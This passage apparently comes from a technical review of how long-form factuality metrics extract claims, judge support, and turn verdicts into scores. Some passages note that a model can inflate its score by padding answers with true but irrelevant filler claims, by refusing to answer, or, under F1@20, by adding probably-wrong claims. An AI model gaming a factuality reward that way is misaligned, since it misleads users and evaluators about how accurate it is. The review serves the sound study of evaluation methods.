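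VeriScore's definition doesn't settle which of these is right. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the sentence could describe either one state or one event and two states. They also found that claims are longer outside biographies. In samples of 200, FActScore's biography claims averaged 7 words, while VeriScore's claims from answers to ELI5 questions averaged 12. Long claims are more likely to be judged inconclusive because the search results have to cover every part.

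*ElementCheck* keeps simple sentences whole. It draws a graph of the things a sentence mentions, linking two of them wherever the sentence states a factual connection between them. If each thing can be reached from every other in at most three links, it checks the whole sentence. Otherwise it checks each link separately, with the full sentence still available, and combines the results into one verdict. This preserves connections such as "solidified", but a single wrong detail makes the whole sentence count as false.

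### Overlapping claims

Splitting can also produce several versions of the same claim. In Song and colleagues' comparison, SAFE extracted four claims about Longwood House, Napoleon's home on Saint Helena: that it is a place, that it is a museum about Napoleon, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best such museums in the world.

The last claim implies the other three, so if the evidence supports it, the answer earns four points for one statement. To see the effect on a score, suppose an answer has three true sentences and two false ones, and a checker splits just one sentence into four nested claims.

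| Sentence that the checker splits | Supported | Counted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 | 60% |
| A true one | 6 | 8 | 75% |
| A false one, wrong only in its last detail | 6 | 8 | 75% |
| A false one, wrong from the first claim on | 3 | 8 | 37.5% |

Nested claims raise the score when the sentence is true, and even when it is false, as long as the error comes late. They lower the score when the error is in the part that all four claims share.

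FActScore's own prompt also produces nested claims. Wanner and colleagues used it to split a sentence about the mathematician John Nash, which mentions his early aptitude and the two mathematics degrees he earned at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, now Carnegie Mellon University, in 1948. They also split it with the prompt from WiCE, a dataset of claims from Wikipedia, and with their own Russell-inspired prompt. The published lists make it possible to work out what a single error would cost under each prompt:

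| Prompt | Claims | Precision if only the year were wrong | Precision if only the place of study were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 9 | 8/9 = 89% | 6/9 = 67% |
| WiCE | 4 | 2/4 = 50% | 2/4 = 50% |
| Russell-inspired | 9 | 6/9 = 67% | 8/9 = 89% |

Both prompts produce nine claims, but FActScore's prompt adds one detail at a time and includes the year only in the last claim, while the Russell-inspired prompt includes it in three. A wrong year therefore makes one claim false under FActScore's prompt and three under the other. Which prompt is stricter depends on which detail is wrong.

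Researchers disagree about whether splitting a text into more claims is better. Wanner and colleagues rate a splitting method by the average number of claims per biography that are supported by the original sentences. Their own prompt scores 42.3, compared with 31.7 for FActScore's and 20.0 for WiCE's. Huang (2025) objects in *DecMetrics* that a model could raise this count by repeatedly paraphrasing the same claim.

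Huang instead measures overlap by grouping claims whenever one implies another. If P(C) is the share of claims in group C, the measure is

semantic entropy = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

The four Longwood House claims all fall into one group, so their entropy is 0. Four unrelated claims would form four groups and have an entropy of log 4, or about 1.39. Huang combines this measure with tests of whether the claims cover the whole text and stay faithful to it, because four unrelated made-up claims would also have high entropy.

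VeriScore reduces overlap but doesn't eliminate it. Amatya and colleagues found that it credited an answer for saying that Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was "a community leader" and again for "an community leader". It also extracted bare song titles from a list and labelled them as supported.

### How far the lists differ in practice

Song and colleagues tested their extractor against SAFE's on 120 texts, 15 from each of eight sources, ranging from Wikipedia articles and biographies to short stories and Reddit posts about personal disputes. GPT-4 extracted the claims for half of the texts and Claude 3 for the other half. Three paid raters compared the two lists for every text. They preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgements, and only slightly in 19 of those. All three raters agreed on 99 of the texts.

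The result is lopsided, but the test was set up in VeriScore's favour. Song and colleagues were testing their own method and asked raters to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore's prompt aims for. To save time and money, they also left out SAFE's relevance check, which might have removed some of the claims that raters disliked, such as "3.2 is a number." The study is good evidence that VeriScore extracts fewer opinions and trivial statements, but it doesn't show that its final scores are more accurate.

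Changing only the splitting method also changes scores. Wanner and colleagues applied six methods to the same 6,000 biographies, 500 from each of 12 models, and kept the rest of FActScore the same. The average score ranged from 24.1% to 35.3%. The lowest average came from a method based on grammatical parsing, and 14% of its claims did not match the original sentence. The other five averages were between 33.0% and 35.3%, although GPT-4's score varied by 5 points. Rankings changed less. FActScore's prompt and the Russell-inspired one put all 12 models in the same order, and WiCE's prompt reversed only two of the 66 pairs, for a Kendall's tau of 0.94. On biographies, a different splitting prompt would not explain reversals as large as those between FActScore and VERIFY on FactBench. It could matter more for conversational prompts, where answers contain more opinions and complex claims.

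Even the same checker can produce different claim lists from the same answer. Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers and got identical lists for fewer than half of them. The lists may be more alike than this suggests, because one reworded claim is enough to make two lists differ. If an answer has 27 claims and each has an independent 97% chance of coming out the same, the two lists will match only 44% of the time. Still, some of the difference between two models' scores may be extraction noise, and comparing the models on the same prompts does not remove it.

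Changing the language model that extracts claims has a similar effect. When Song and colleagues trained a small Mistral model to imitate GPT-4's extraction, its output matched GPT-4's exactly in 43.7% of 300 comparisons.

### True but irrelevant claims

A claim can be checkable and true without answering the question. Amatya and colleagues call such a supported claim a filler claim. When they asked one model for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, it replied that it had no information about him and described garden designers in general. VeriScore extracted claims such as "Garden designers consider the climate when designing gardens" and marked them as supported.

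Suppose an answer contains 10 relevant claims, 9 supported and 1 unsupported, along with 10 filler claims. The three ways of handling filler give very different scores:

| Treatment of filler | Example | Supported / counted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it against the answer | FActScore's human labels | 9/20 | 0.45 |
| Drop it | SAFE | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| Credit it | VeriScore | 19/20 | 0.95 |

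The difference between dropping and crediting filler looks small here but is larger for F1@K, because filler also counts towards recall. With K set to 20, F1@K would be 0.60 without the filler and 0.95 with it. A model can therefore raise a training reward that counts supported claims by adding filler.

FActScore's automatic version has no "irrelevant" label, but it would probably mark most filler as unsupported, because general remarks about garden designers are unlikely to appear on one designer's Wikipedia page.

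SAFE appears not to credit irrelevant claims, based on results reported by Amatya and colleagues, although they list it among the metrics that do. On LongFact, SAFE extracted an average of 46.00 claims per answer from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and labelled 30.54 supported and 14.71 unsupported. The reported precision of 67.5% equals 30.54 divided by 45.25, the total of supported and unsupported claims, so the denominator excludes the remaining 0.75 claims, which are presumably the irrelevant ones.

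#### What counts as irrelevant

Min and colleagues' annotators labelled a fact irrelevant if it was off topic or elaborated on something false. For example, one sentence says that the singer Ylona Garcia appeared in three television shows, but Wikipedia supports only one of these appearances. Annotators marked the other two appearances as unsupported. They marked the statements that those two programmes are TV shows as irrelevant, because these matter only if she appeared in them. They marked the statement that the remaining programme is a TV show as supported.

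The sentence produced eight facts: four supported, two unsupported and two irrelevant. Its precision is 50% if the irrelevant facts count as errors, 67% if they are excluded, and 75% if a checker marks them as true.

The same choice would change the published FActScore results for whole models. The middle column below recalculates them without irrelevant facts. The last column gives an upper limit on the score from a checker that credits irrelevant facts, since annotators did not check whether those facts were true.

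| Model | Irrelevant facts count against the score (published) | Irrelevant facts dropped | Irrelevant facts credited, if all true |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 49.5% | 56.6% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 64.5% | 67.9% |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5% | 85.4% | 87.8% |

Dropping irrelevant facts raises the scores of InstructGPT and ChatGPT by 6 to 7 points and PerplexityAI's by 14, widening PerplexityAI's lead over ChatGPT from 13 points to 21. The ranking of the three models doesn't change, but a shift this uneven could easily reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

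PerplexityAI gains the most partly because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person. Sentences that were off topic in their own right appeared in 24.7% of its biographies, compared with 0.5% of InstructGPT's and 1.3% of ChatGPT's. InstructGPT's irrelevant facts mostly elaborated on false ones, so dropping them makes its errors look less extensive than they were.

#### Adding a relevance filter to VeriScore

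Amatya and colleagues measured the effect of filler on VeriScore by having a language model label each claim as relevant or irrelevant to the prompt and giving credit only for supported claims that were relevant. They scored the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and versions of it that they had trained with published methods for improving factuality. The prompts were the FActScore biographies and Alpaca-Fact, a set of fact-seeking instructions. The table gives precision in percent and leaves out one method, FAITH, whose answers were only a few words long.

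| Training method | Biographies | Biographies, filtered | Alpaca-Fact | Alpaca-Fact, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1 | 28.3 | 61.8 | 49.1 |
| FLAME | 33.8 | 29.4 | 62.1 | 50.0 |
| FactAlign | 34.3 | 28.4 | 59.8 | 48.4 |
| KnowRL | 28.1 | 23.7 | 58.2 | 47.1 |
| FactGRPO | 34.2 | 30.1 | 62.4 | 47.1 |

The filter lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact. It also moved the untrained model from first to fourth on biographies, and FactGRPO from first to joint last on Alpaca-Fact. Most of the gaps between models are small, though, and only KnowRL's lower precision on biographies differs significantly from the untrained model's, with or without the filter.

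These drops are large because the filter appears to keep irrelevant claims in the denominator, as FActScore's human labels do. On Alpaca-Fact, the untrained model's credited claims fell 20%, from 19.9 to 15.9 per answer, and its precision fell by about the same proportion. If the filter had also removed irrelevant claims from the denominator, as SAFE's does, the average counts suggest that precision would have fallen by at most about 5 points. VeriScore's scores would then have looked much less inflated.

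The size of the drop also depends on whether the relevance labels are right. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 300 claims without seeing the model's labels. Where the two agreed, they confirmed 99% of the claims the model had labelled relevant but only 55% of those it had labelled irrelevant, even though their instructions were to choose "irrelevant" when unsure. Amatya and colleagues therefore treat the drops as an upper bound.

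SAFE's relevance check had a similar problem in an audit by Song and colleagues, who were again assessing a competitor to their own method. They ran SAFE's extraction steps on five texts, and the check removed 11% of 211 claims. They judged 58% of the removed claims relevant and the rest tautologies or not claims at all. For example, one question asked about the interiors of beautiful castles and whether any were especially beautiful. The answer recommended Castello Maniace in Sicily, and SAFE discarded the claim about when it was built. With only about 23 removed claims, the percentage is rough, but in both audits around half of the claims that a language model rejected as irrelevant should have been kept.

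## What counts as supported

Once the claims are extracted, a checker decides whether its evidence supports each one. Support differs from truth because a source can omit a true statement or contain a false one. Min and colleagues judge claims against a chosen source because sources can conflict and readers differ in which they trust.

ChatGPT's biography of Hibo Wardere mentioned her memoir about female genital mutilation. Google Books lists the memoir, but Wikipedia didn't mention it, so the claim counted as unsupported. A false claim can also count as supported. Wikipedia's text credited Sajid Nadiadwala with several debut-director awards for the film *Kick*, but a Wikipedia table correctly listed one. PerplexityAI repeated the false version, and a checker that retrieved only the text would probably have accepted it.

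Min and colleagues took 30 unsupported facts from ChatGPT's biographies of little-known people, searched the whole web for them, and found support for three. Because the sample is so small, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%.

### Where FActScore's assumptions fail

FActScore assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact. Two annotators agreed on about 91% of the facts they both labelled, but some facts were debatable even when checked against Wikipedia. One was "Gerhard Fischer is an inventor". The title of his Wikipedia article calls him an inventor, but he patented a metal detector, which Alexander Graham Bell had invented decades earlier. Another was that the actor Chadwick Boseman was a producer. Wikipedia didn't describe him as one, although he had produced a music video. About 70% of the disagreements involved debatable facts, and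 most of the rest were annotation mistakes.

The second assumption is that all facts matter equally. PerplexityAI gave 2023 instead of 2020 as the year the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen. It also named William Waldegrave's grandfather as King James II, who was actually the grandfather of the first Earl Waldegrave. Each error counts as one wrong fact, although the second is arguably much worse. The assumption is harder to defend outside biographies. In a medical answer, a wrong dose would lower the score no more than a wrong approval date for the same drug.

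FActScore also assumes that the source doesn't contradict itself. In Wikipedia's article on the Australian politician Tim Fischer, the text gave his term as ambassador to the Holy See as 2009 to 2012, but a table gave 2008 as the first year. A checker could accept or reject "from 2009" depending on which passage it retrieved. Conflicts are likely to be more common on the open web. VeriScore allows no contradictory results, so a single mistaken page can make it reject a true claim.

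### When the evidence is missing

All five checkers reject a claim that the evidence contradicts, but they differ when the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

| Checker | Evidence contradicts the claim | Evidence doesn't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Not supported | Not supported |
| SAFE | Not supported | Not supported |
| VeriScore | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| VERIFY | Unsupported | Undecidable |
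| Factcheck-GPT | False | The judging model decides from memory |

Suppose an answer contains 20 claims. The evidence supports 12, contradicts one and doesn't settle the other seven, four of which are true.

| Treatment of the seven unsettled claims | Supported / counted | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as unsupported or undecidable | 12/20 | 60% |
| Leave them out | 12/13 | 92% |
| Ask a model that accepts six from memory | 18/20 | 90% |
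| Accept the four true ones | 16/20 | 80% |

VERIFY's third label therefore doesn't affect the precision that Fatahi Bayat and colleagues use to compare models. It matters only for the hallucination score and for anyone who reads the individual verdicts.

Evidence often neither supports nor contradicts a claim. When Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims for VeriScore, 55% were supported, about 3% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. VeriScore would call both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported", but the evidence refuted only about one in 16 of them. A VeriScore precision of 55% therefore doesn't mean that 45% of the claims are false.

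The proportion of refuted claims depends on the source and on the answers. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims from PerplexityAI and found that 13 were each directly contradicted by a sentence in Wikipedia. Biographies contain many claims about dates, names and awards, which a detailed article can often refute.

For another seven of the 30, the annotators relied on the claim's absence from Wikipedia. PerplexityAI listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among the actress Julia Faye's films, but neither her page nor the film's page mentioned the other. This is fairly good evidence of an error, since Wikipedia would normally record a notable role. PerplexityAI also said that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charity, which his page didn't mention. That omission is much weaker evidence, because many biographies leave out donations.

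An automatic checker has more trouble when a source doesn't mention a claim, because it usually reads only a few passages. Min and colleagues studied 30 wrong verdicts from a version of their checker that used ChatGPT as the judge. In 21 of them, the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence for or against the claim. Confirming that an actor did not appear in a film, for instance, can require reading the whole page.

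The search results support some of the claims that VeriScore rejects. In their 300-claim audit, Amatya and colleagues also checked VeriScore's verdicts against web evidence. Where the two annotators agreed, they confirmed 97% of its "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. The claims VeriScore labels "unsupported" therefore include some that the evidence refutes, many that it doesn't settle, and some that it supports but the judge rejected because it misread the evidence.

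#### Relying on the judge's memory

Factcheck-GPT avoids penalizing a true claim just because the search failed, but its verdict then depends on the judging model's own knowledge. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues give an example in which Llama 3.1 405B recommended tools for testing prompts on several language models. It described "Prompt Engineering" as a platform, although prompt engineering is a technique. It also said that LLaMA, a family of language models, was a framework that supported models from other companies. Factcheck-GPT accepted all four claims, while VERIFY labeled two contradicted and two undecidable. The researchers chose the example to illustrate the strengths of VERIFY, their own checker, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

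Min and colleagues tested judging from memory more systematically by having ChatGPT judge biographies with and without Wikipedia passages. The table shows each system's estimated FActScore, in percent.

| Judge | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| ChatGPT with Wikipedia passages | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |
| ChatGPT from memory | 82.1 | 90.1 | 74.8 |

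When ChatGPT judged answers without the passages, it overestimated InstructGPT's score by 40 points and its own by 32, but PerplexityAI's by only 3. This put PerplexityAI last instead of first. One likely reason is that a judge has trouble recognizing false statements it would produce itself.

Factcheck-GPT uses memory only when the search finds nothing useful, so the effect on its scores should be smaller. But the claims it checks from memory are often about obscure subjects, where models' memory also tends to be poor. This fallback may help explain why Factcheck-GPT gives the highest scores on FactBench, although its coarser claims could also contribute.

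Memory can also influence a judge that has been given evidence. Several methods that Min and colleagues tested, including one given retrieved Wikipedia passages, accepted the claim that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name. A method that relied on word probabilities estimated from Wikipedia rejected the claim, using a passage that described Oboh as Canadian.

### Undecidable claims and the larger Llama model

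VERIFY gives Llama 3.1 405B a lower precision than Llama 3.1 70B on all three FactBench tiers, even though larger models usually know more. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found that the 405B model had a lower share of contradicted claims but the highest share of undecidable claims of the four models.

They then read the 30 cases where the smaller model led by the most. The larger model often used adjectives such as "solid", "exclusive" and "well-known", while the smaller one described things more plainly. For example, both models recommended the same guide to the Debian operating system. The smaller one called it a guidebook to Debian basics, which VERIFY marked as supported. The larger one called it "a solid foundation" for understanding the basics. VERIFY found a source that praised the book but criticized its lack of depth, and labelled the claim undecidable.

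A separate classifier labelled 9.4% of the larger model's claims subjective, compared with 7.5% of the smaller model's. If all the additional subjective claims were counted as undecidable instead of supported, precision would fall by 1.9 points. That could account for the gap between the two models on the Hard tier (1.5 points) and the Moderate tier (0.7), but not for the whole gap on the Easy tier (2.7). Subjective wording is therefore a plausible explanation for much of the difference, though probably not all of it. The 30 cases can't show how much it explains because the researchers selected them for their large gaps.

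Undecidable claims are also more likely to be true for some models than for others. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues had two annotators check 570 of them, from 25 answers by each model:

| Model | Undecidable claims that were factual |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 51.0% |

The average was 57%, so the researchers set the penalty in the hallucination score at one half. But about 32% of GPT-4o's undecidable claims were not factual, compared with 49% of the larger Llama's, so this penalty is too harsh on GPT-4o and about right for Llama.

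Precision applies the full penalty for every undecidable claim, so the effect on precision can be larger. If 15% of each model's claims were undecidable, crediting the factual ones would raise GPT-4o's precision by 10.3 points and the larger Llama's by 7.7, widening GPT-4o's lead by 2.6 points. But if 20% of Llama's claims were undecidable, its precision would rise by 10.2 points and the lead would barely change. Correcting the scores would require knowing how many undecidable claims each model makes and how many of them are true.

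The audit is small. If each model contributed about 140 claims, the 17-point difference between GPT-4o and the larger Llama would have a margin of error of roughly 11 points. The real margin is probably wider, since claims from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together.

### Replacing web search with Wikipedia

FActScore and SAFE extract claims with almost the same prompt, yet SAFE's scores are 8 to 10 points higher on the Hard tier of FactBench. This is probably partly because SAFE checks claims against Google search results instead of Wikipedia, but the two checkers also differ in other steps.

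Amatya and colleagues isolated the effect of the source more carefully. They took the claims that VeriScore had already extracted from biographies by an untrained model and five trained versions of it. They used the same verifier but replaced the web results with passages from the subject's own article in a 2023 copy of English Wikipedia. They also had to change the retrieval method, replacing Google with BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, to select passages from the article.

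Precision fell by about 20 points for every model that wrote full-length answers when claims were checked against Wikipedia instead of the web. The web supported nearly all of the claims that Wikipedia did, plus many others, and Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the web-supported claims. The untrained model averaged 12 web-supported claims per biography. If Wikipedia supported two fifths of those, about seven, or a quarter of all the model's claims, would no longer count as supported, without any change to the text.

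The evidence source also changed how the models ranked on precision for biographies. The models trained with FLAME and FactGRPO scored about 1 point below the untrained model with web evidence but above it with Wikipedia, where FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant. KnowRL scored significantly below the untrained model with both sources.

One possible explanation is that Wikipedia also acts as a relevance filter, because an article about one person is unlikely to support filler claims. Amatya and colleagues' own relevance filter also moved FLAME and FactGRPO above the untrained model, but they did not test whether the same claims caused both changes.

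The verifier also made different errors with the new source. Where the two annotators agreed, they confirmed 76% of the verifier's acceptances using Wikipedia and 97% using the web. They confirmed 78% of its rejections using Wikipedia and 65% using the web. The change in scores therefore reflects both what the sources contain and how well the verifier and retrieval method handled them.

Changing the source doesn't always change a comparison much. FactAlign's lead on LongFact was 2.7 points with web evidence and 3.1 points when Amatya and colleagues used a 2021 copy of Wikipedia instead. They searched 33 million passages from across Wikipedia rather than a single article. The two results suggest that the range of pages a checker can search may matter as much as whether they come from Wikipedia.

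### Errors that depend on the model being judged

Even with the right evidence, a verifier makes two kinds of error. It can reject a supported claim or accept an unsupported one. Let p be the true share of unsupported claims in a model's answers, r the share of supported claims that the verifier wrongly rejects, and a the share of unsupported claims that it wrongly accepts. The error rate that the verifier reports is then

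measured error = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)r

If r and a are the same for two models, the measured difference between them is

measured difference = (p₁ − p₂)(1 − a − r)

As long as a and r add up to less than 1, the difference shrinks but the better model still scores higher, apart from sampling noise. A verifier can therefore be quite inaccurate and still rank models correctly, provided its error rates are the same for all of them.

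Godbole and Jia found that verifiers often don't meet this condition. One of their datasets, RAGTruth-MARCO, contains answers that six models wrote from supplied passages. The table shows the percentage of unsupported claims according to human labels and according to each of the two best verifiers in the study.

| Model being judged | Human labels | GPT-4-turbo | Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
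| GPT-4 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.9 | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.6 | 21.0 | 26.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.0 | 22.8 | 24.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7.0 | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.4 | 23.4 | 23.9 |

GPT-4-turbo overstates GPT-4's error rate by 2.6 points and Llama 2 70B's by 17.4, which turns a true difference of 3 points between the two models into a measured difference of almost 18. These figures imply that GPT-4-turbo rejected at most about 3% of GPT-4's supported claims and at least 18% of Llama 2 70B's.

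Bespoke-MiniCheck isn't a GPT model but shows the same pattern, so the pattern may not come from GPT-4-turbo favouring models from its own family. Bespoke-MiniCheck also ranks Llama 2 70B below Mistral 7B, although human annotators found less than half as many unsupported claims in Llama's answers. The measured difference between the two is only 2.3 points, so this reversal could be chance.

Differences in writing style may be part of the reason. Godbole and Jia measured how many of the two-word sequences in each claim also appeared in the source document. Verifiers more often rejected supported claims that shared little wording with the source, and more often accepted unsupported claims that took most of their wording from it. In summaries and long answers to questions, verifiers caught only about half of the unsupported claims with high overlap. A model that paraphrases would therefore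 tend to have more of its supported claims rejected than one that copies. Godbole and Jia didn't test whether this explains the results for the Llama models.

Some verifiers also have to split long documents into chunks and check a claim against each one, so a claim that combines facts from distant parts of a document may not be supported by any single chunk. When Godbole and Jia had Bespoke-MiniCheck split documents of more than 500 words into chunks, it accepted claims about 6% less often on average. This puts models that combine information from across a document at a disadvantage.

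The errors can even go in opposite directions on the same dataset. On ExpertQA, which contains questions written by specialists, human annotators found that 16.7% of Bing Chat's claims were unsupported, compared with 20.3% for a version of GPT-4 that answered from retrieved documents. GPT-4-turbo reported 34.1% for Bing Chat and 9.8% for the GPT-4 system, turning a small difference into a large one in the other direction. It was a poor judge of this dataset in general, with a balanced accuracy of 61%, where guessing would give 50%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of a verifier's accuracy on supported claims and on unsupported ones.)

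This can change how a complete checker ranks models. When Min and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge, with Wikipedia passages, it overestimated InstructGPT's score by 14 points and ChatGPT's by 17, but PerplexityAI's by only 0.1. It therefore scored ChatGPT at 75.4% and PerplexityAI at 71.6%, although human labels put PerplexityAI 13 points ahead. Adding the stricter word-probability test restored the correct order.

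In Godbole and Jia's detailed results, MiniCheck-RoBERTa, one of the smaller verifiers, reversed a significant difference for one of six pairs on RAGTruth-MARCO. This is the one exception to their finding that no verifier did so. On three of the same six pairs, GPT-4-turbo either missed a significant difference or found a false one.

Godbole and Jia also tried to correct the measured error rates. Bespoke-MiniCheck scores each claim from 0 to 1 and normally accepts those scoring at least 0.5. They adjusted this threshold until the measured error rate for one model matched the rate from human labels, then used the new threshold on the other five. On RAGTruth-MARCO, the average error in the estimates fell from 14.4 points to 3.4. On another dataset, in which models described businesses using data from Yelp, it fell from 15.4 to 6.0.

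Choosing the threshold with the best balanced accuracy instead increased the average error on RAGTruth-MARCO to 20.2 points. Even with the better method, the largest error for a single model averaged 6.7 points on RAGTruth-MARCO and 13.1 on the Yelp data. Errors that large could reorder models whose true scores are only a few points apart.

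## How verdicts become one number

Two checkers that extract the same claims and reach the same verdicts can still rank answers differently if they use different formulas to turn verdicts into a score. Suppose two models answer the same question. Answer A contains 10 claims, 9 of them supported, and answer B contains 40, 26 of them supported. A is more accurate, but B has nearly three times as many supported claims, as well as 14 unsupported claims compared with A's one.

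### Precision, F1@K and the hallucination score

Factual precision, S/T, is 0.90 for A and 0.65 for B. The number of claims makes no difference, so an answer with a single supported claim would score 1.00 and beat both.

F1@K, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, also takes account of how much an answer covers. If K is 20, A's recall is 9/20, or 0.45, and its F1@20 is 0.60. B has more than 20 supported claims, so its recall is 1 and its F1@20 is 0.79. The order of the two answers depends on K and flips near K = 13:

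| K | Answer A | Answer B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.79 | A |
| 12 | 0.82 | 0.79 | A |
| 13 | 0.78 | 0.79 | B |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.79 | B |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.37 | B |

Substituting S/T for precision and S/K for recall makes the role of K clearer:

F1@K = 2S / (T + K) if S is at most K

F1@K = 2S / (T + S) if S is greater than K

When K is very large, the total number of claims, T, hardly matters, and the score is roughly proportional to the number of supported claims, S. When K is smaller than S, the score depends only on precision. An answer with exactly K claims has an F1@K equal to its precision. Longer answers generally score above their precision, and shorter ones below it.

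VERIFY's hallucination score counts errors, so lower is better. It adds the unsupported units to half the undecidable ones, then divides the sum by the square root of all checked units. If the evidence contradicts every failed claim, A scores 0.32 and B scores 2.21. If every failed claim is undecidable instead, the scores halve to 0.16 and 1.11, so A does better in both cases.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues divide by the square root of the number of claims so that the many correct statements in a long answer don't mask its errors. This makes longer answers score worse at the same error rate. An answer with one contradicted claim out of 10 scores 0.32, and one with four out of 40 scores 0.63, although both have a precision of 0.90. The square root probably also affected which prompts were chosen for FactBench, since a prompt that drew long answers could qualify with a lower error rate.

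The formulas also differ in when adding a claim raises the expected score. Suppose an eleventh claim could be added to answer A, and the evidence will either support or contradict it. The table shows how likely support must be for the addition to raise the expected score.

| Score | Minimum chance of support |
|---|---|
| Precision | 90% |
| F1@5 | 90% |
| F1@20 | 30% |
| Hallucination score | 95% |

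Under F1@20, the author gains by including a claim that is probably wrong.

Precision and the hallucination score usually rank models the same way. The seven models on the FactBench leaderboard form 63 pairs across the three tiers, and the two scores put only three of those pairs in opposite order. These are the two Llama models on the Moderate tier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large 2 on the Hard tier, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the Easy tier. In all three pairs, the models' precision differs by less than a point.

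### Where K comes from

For SAFE, Wei and colleagues treat K as the number of facts users want, and evaluators can adjust it. FactAlign sets K to 100. This is a demanding target, since the LongFact answers that Amatya and colleagues scored averaged only about 46 claims.

When K is high, each unsupported claim lowers F1@K only slightly. FactAlign raised precision by 5.5 points over the original model but F1@100 by only 2.7 points. On average, its answers had 2.7 fewer unsupported claims and 1.9 more supported ones. Based on these averages, the additional supported claims account for about 70% of the gain in F1@100, even though the reduction in unsupported claims was larger.

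In VeriScore, Song and colleagues set K, the number of supported claims needed for full recall, to the median number of claims in the answers. That median includes unsupported claims, so an answer with the median number of claims reaches full recall only if all of them are supported.

*Only Say What You Know* instead sets K to the median number of supported claims, which is lower. If a typical answer has 30 claims and 18 are supported, it scores 0.60 with K at 30 and 0.75 with K at 18. Two papers can therefore report VeriScores that differ by 15 points on the same verdicts.

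Taking the median also makes each model's score depend on which other models are in the comparison. Suppose A leads B by 0.82 to 0.79 when the median is 12. If researchers add a wordier model and the median rises to 14, A's score drops to 0.75 and B takes the lead, although neither answer has changed.

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues measured this effect by rescoring the same answers with values of K from five different pools of models. These are the F1@K scores for biographies:

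| Pool that set K | K | Untrained | FLAME | FactAlign | KnowRL | FactGRPO | FAITH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve models, five of them FAITH variants | 5 | 0.442 | 0.435 | 0.427 | 0.421 | 0.464 | 0.164 |
| Ten models | 14 | 0.398 | 0.394 | 0.384 | 0.378 | 0.430 | 0.068 |
| Nine models | 20 | 0.371 | 0.367 | 0.357 | 0.350 | 0.399 | 0.049 |
| Six models | 23 | 0.357 | 0.353 | 0.342 | 0.336 | 0.382 | 0.043 |
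| One model | 29 | 0.331 | 0.326 | 0.315 | 0.311 | 0.347 | 0.034 |

Every model's score falls by more than 0.1 from the top row to the bottom. The scores of the five models that write full-length answers differ by at most 0.052 in any row, so the choice of pool affects the score about twice as much as the choice of training method. K is lowest in the first pool, probably because FAITH's biographies average three words and five models with such short answers pull the median down.

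But the ranking is the same in every row. On Alpaca-Fact, only FactAlign and KnowRL change places, and they are never more than 0.004 apart. The ranking is stable largely because the five full-length models write answers of similar length, averaging 24 to 30 claims per biography. Answers A and B, by contrast, differ fourfold in length. K is therefore most likely to change a ranking when some models write much more than others.

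The choice of K can also determine whether a difference is statistically significant. With K at 20 and irrelevant claims filtered out, FactGRPO scored significantly higher than the untrained model on biographies, by 0.017. When Amatya and colleagues added a retrained version of FactGRPO to the pool, the median rose to 23, and with K at 23 the gain was no longer significant. They kept K at 20 so that adding one model would not change all the other scores.

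### Averaging over answers

Researchers usually calculate precision for each answer and average the results, which gives an answer with two claims as much weight as one with fifty. The alternative is to pool the claims from all answers and calculate precision once. In Amatya and colleagues' biography results, the untrained model's precision is 35.1% when averaged over answers, and FLAME's is 33.8%. Pooling the claims raises these figures to about 43% and 45%, which puts FLAME ahead. The pooled figures are higher, probably because answers with few claims tend to have low precision and answers with none count as zero in the average.

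Averaging F1@K can rank a model above one that has both higher average precision and higher average recall. On biographies, FactGRPO had lower average precision than the untrained model (34.2% against 35.1%) and lower average recall (46.6% against 47.2%), but higher average F1@20 (38.3% against 37.0%).

This can happen because an answer's F1@K is low whenever its precision or recall is low. Suppose one model writes two answers, one with 5 claims, all supported, and one with 60 claims, 15 of them supported. With K at 20, its precision averages 0.63 and its recall 0.50, but its F1@20 averages only 0.39. A second model writes two answers with 20 claims each, 9 of them supported, and averages 0.45 on all three measures. The second model has lower precision and recall but a higher F1@20, because its answers are the same length. FactGRPO's answers may likewise have varied less in length than the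 untrained model's.

### Refusals and answers without claims

Because FActScore leaves out refusals, a model can raise its score by declining to answer, as Min and colleagues acknowledge. Their human labels show how much the results would change if refusals counted as zero:

| Model | Prompts answered | Refusals left out (published) | Refusals counted as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 99.5% | 42.5% | 42.3% |
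| ChatGPT | 85.8% | 58.3% | 50.0% |
| PerplexityAI | 90.7% | 71.5% | 64.9% |

Counting refusals as zero halves ChatGPT's lead over InstructGPT, from 15.8 points to 7.7.

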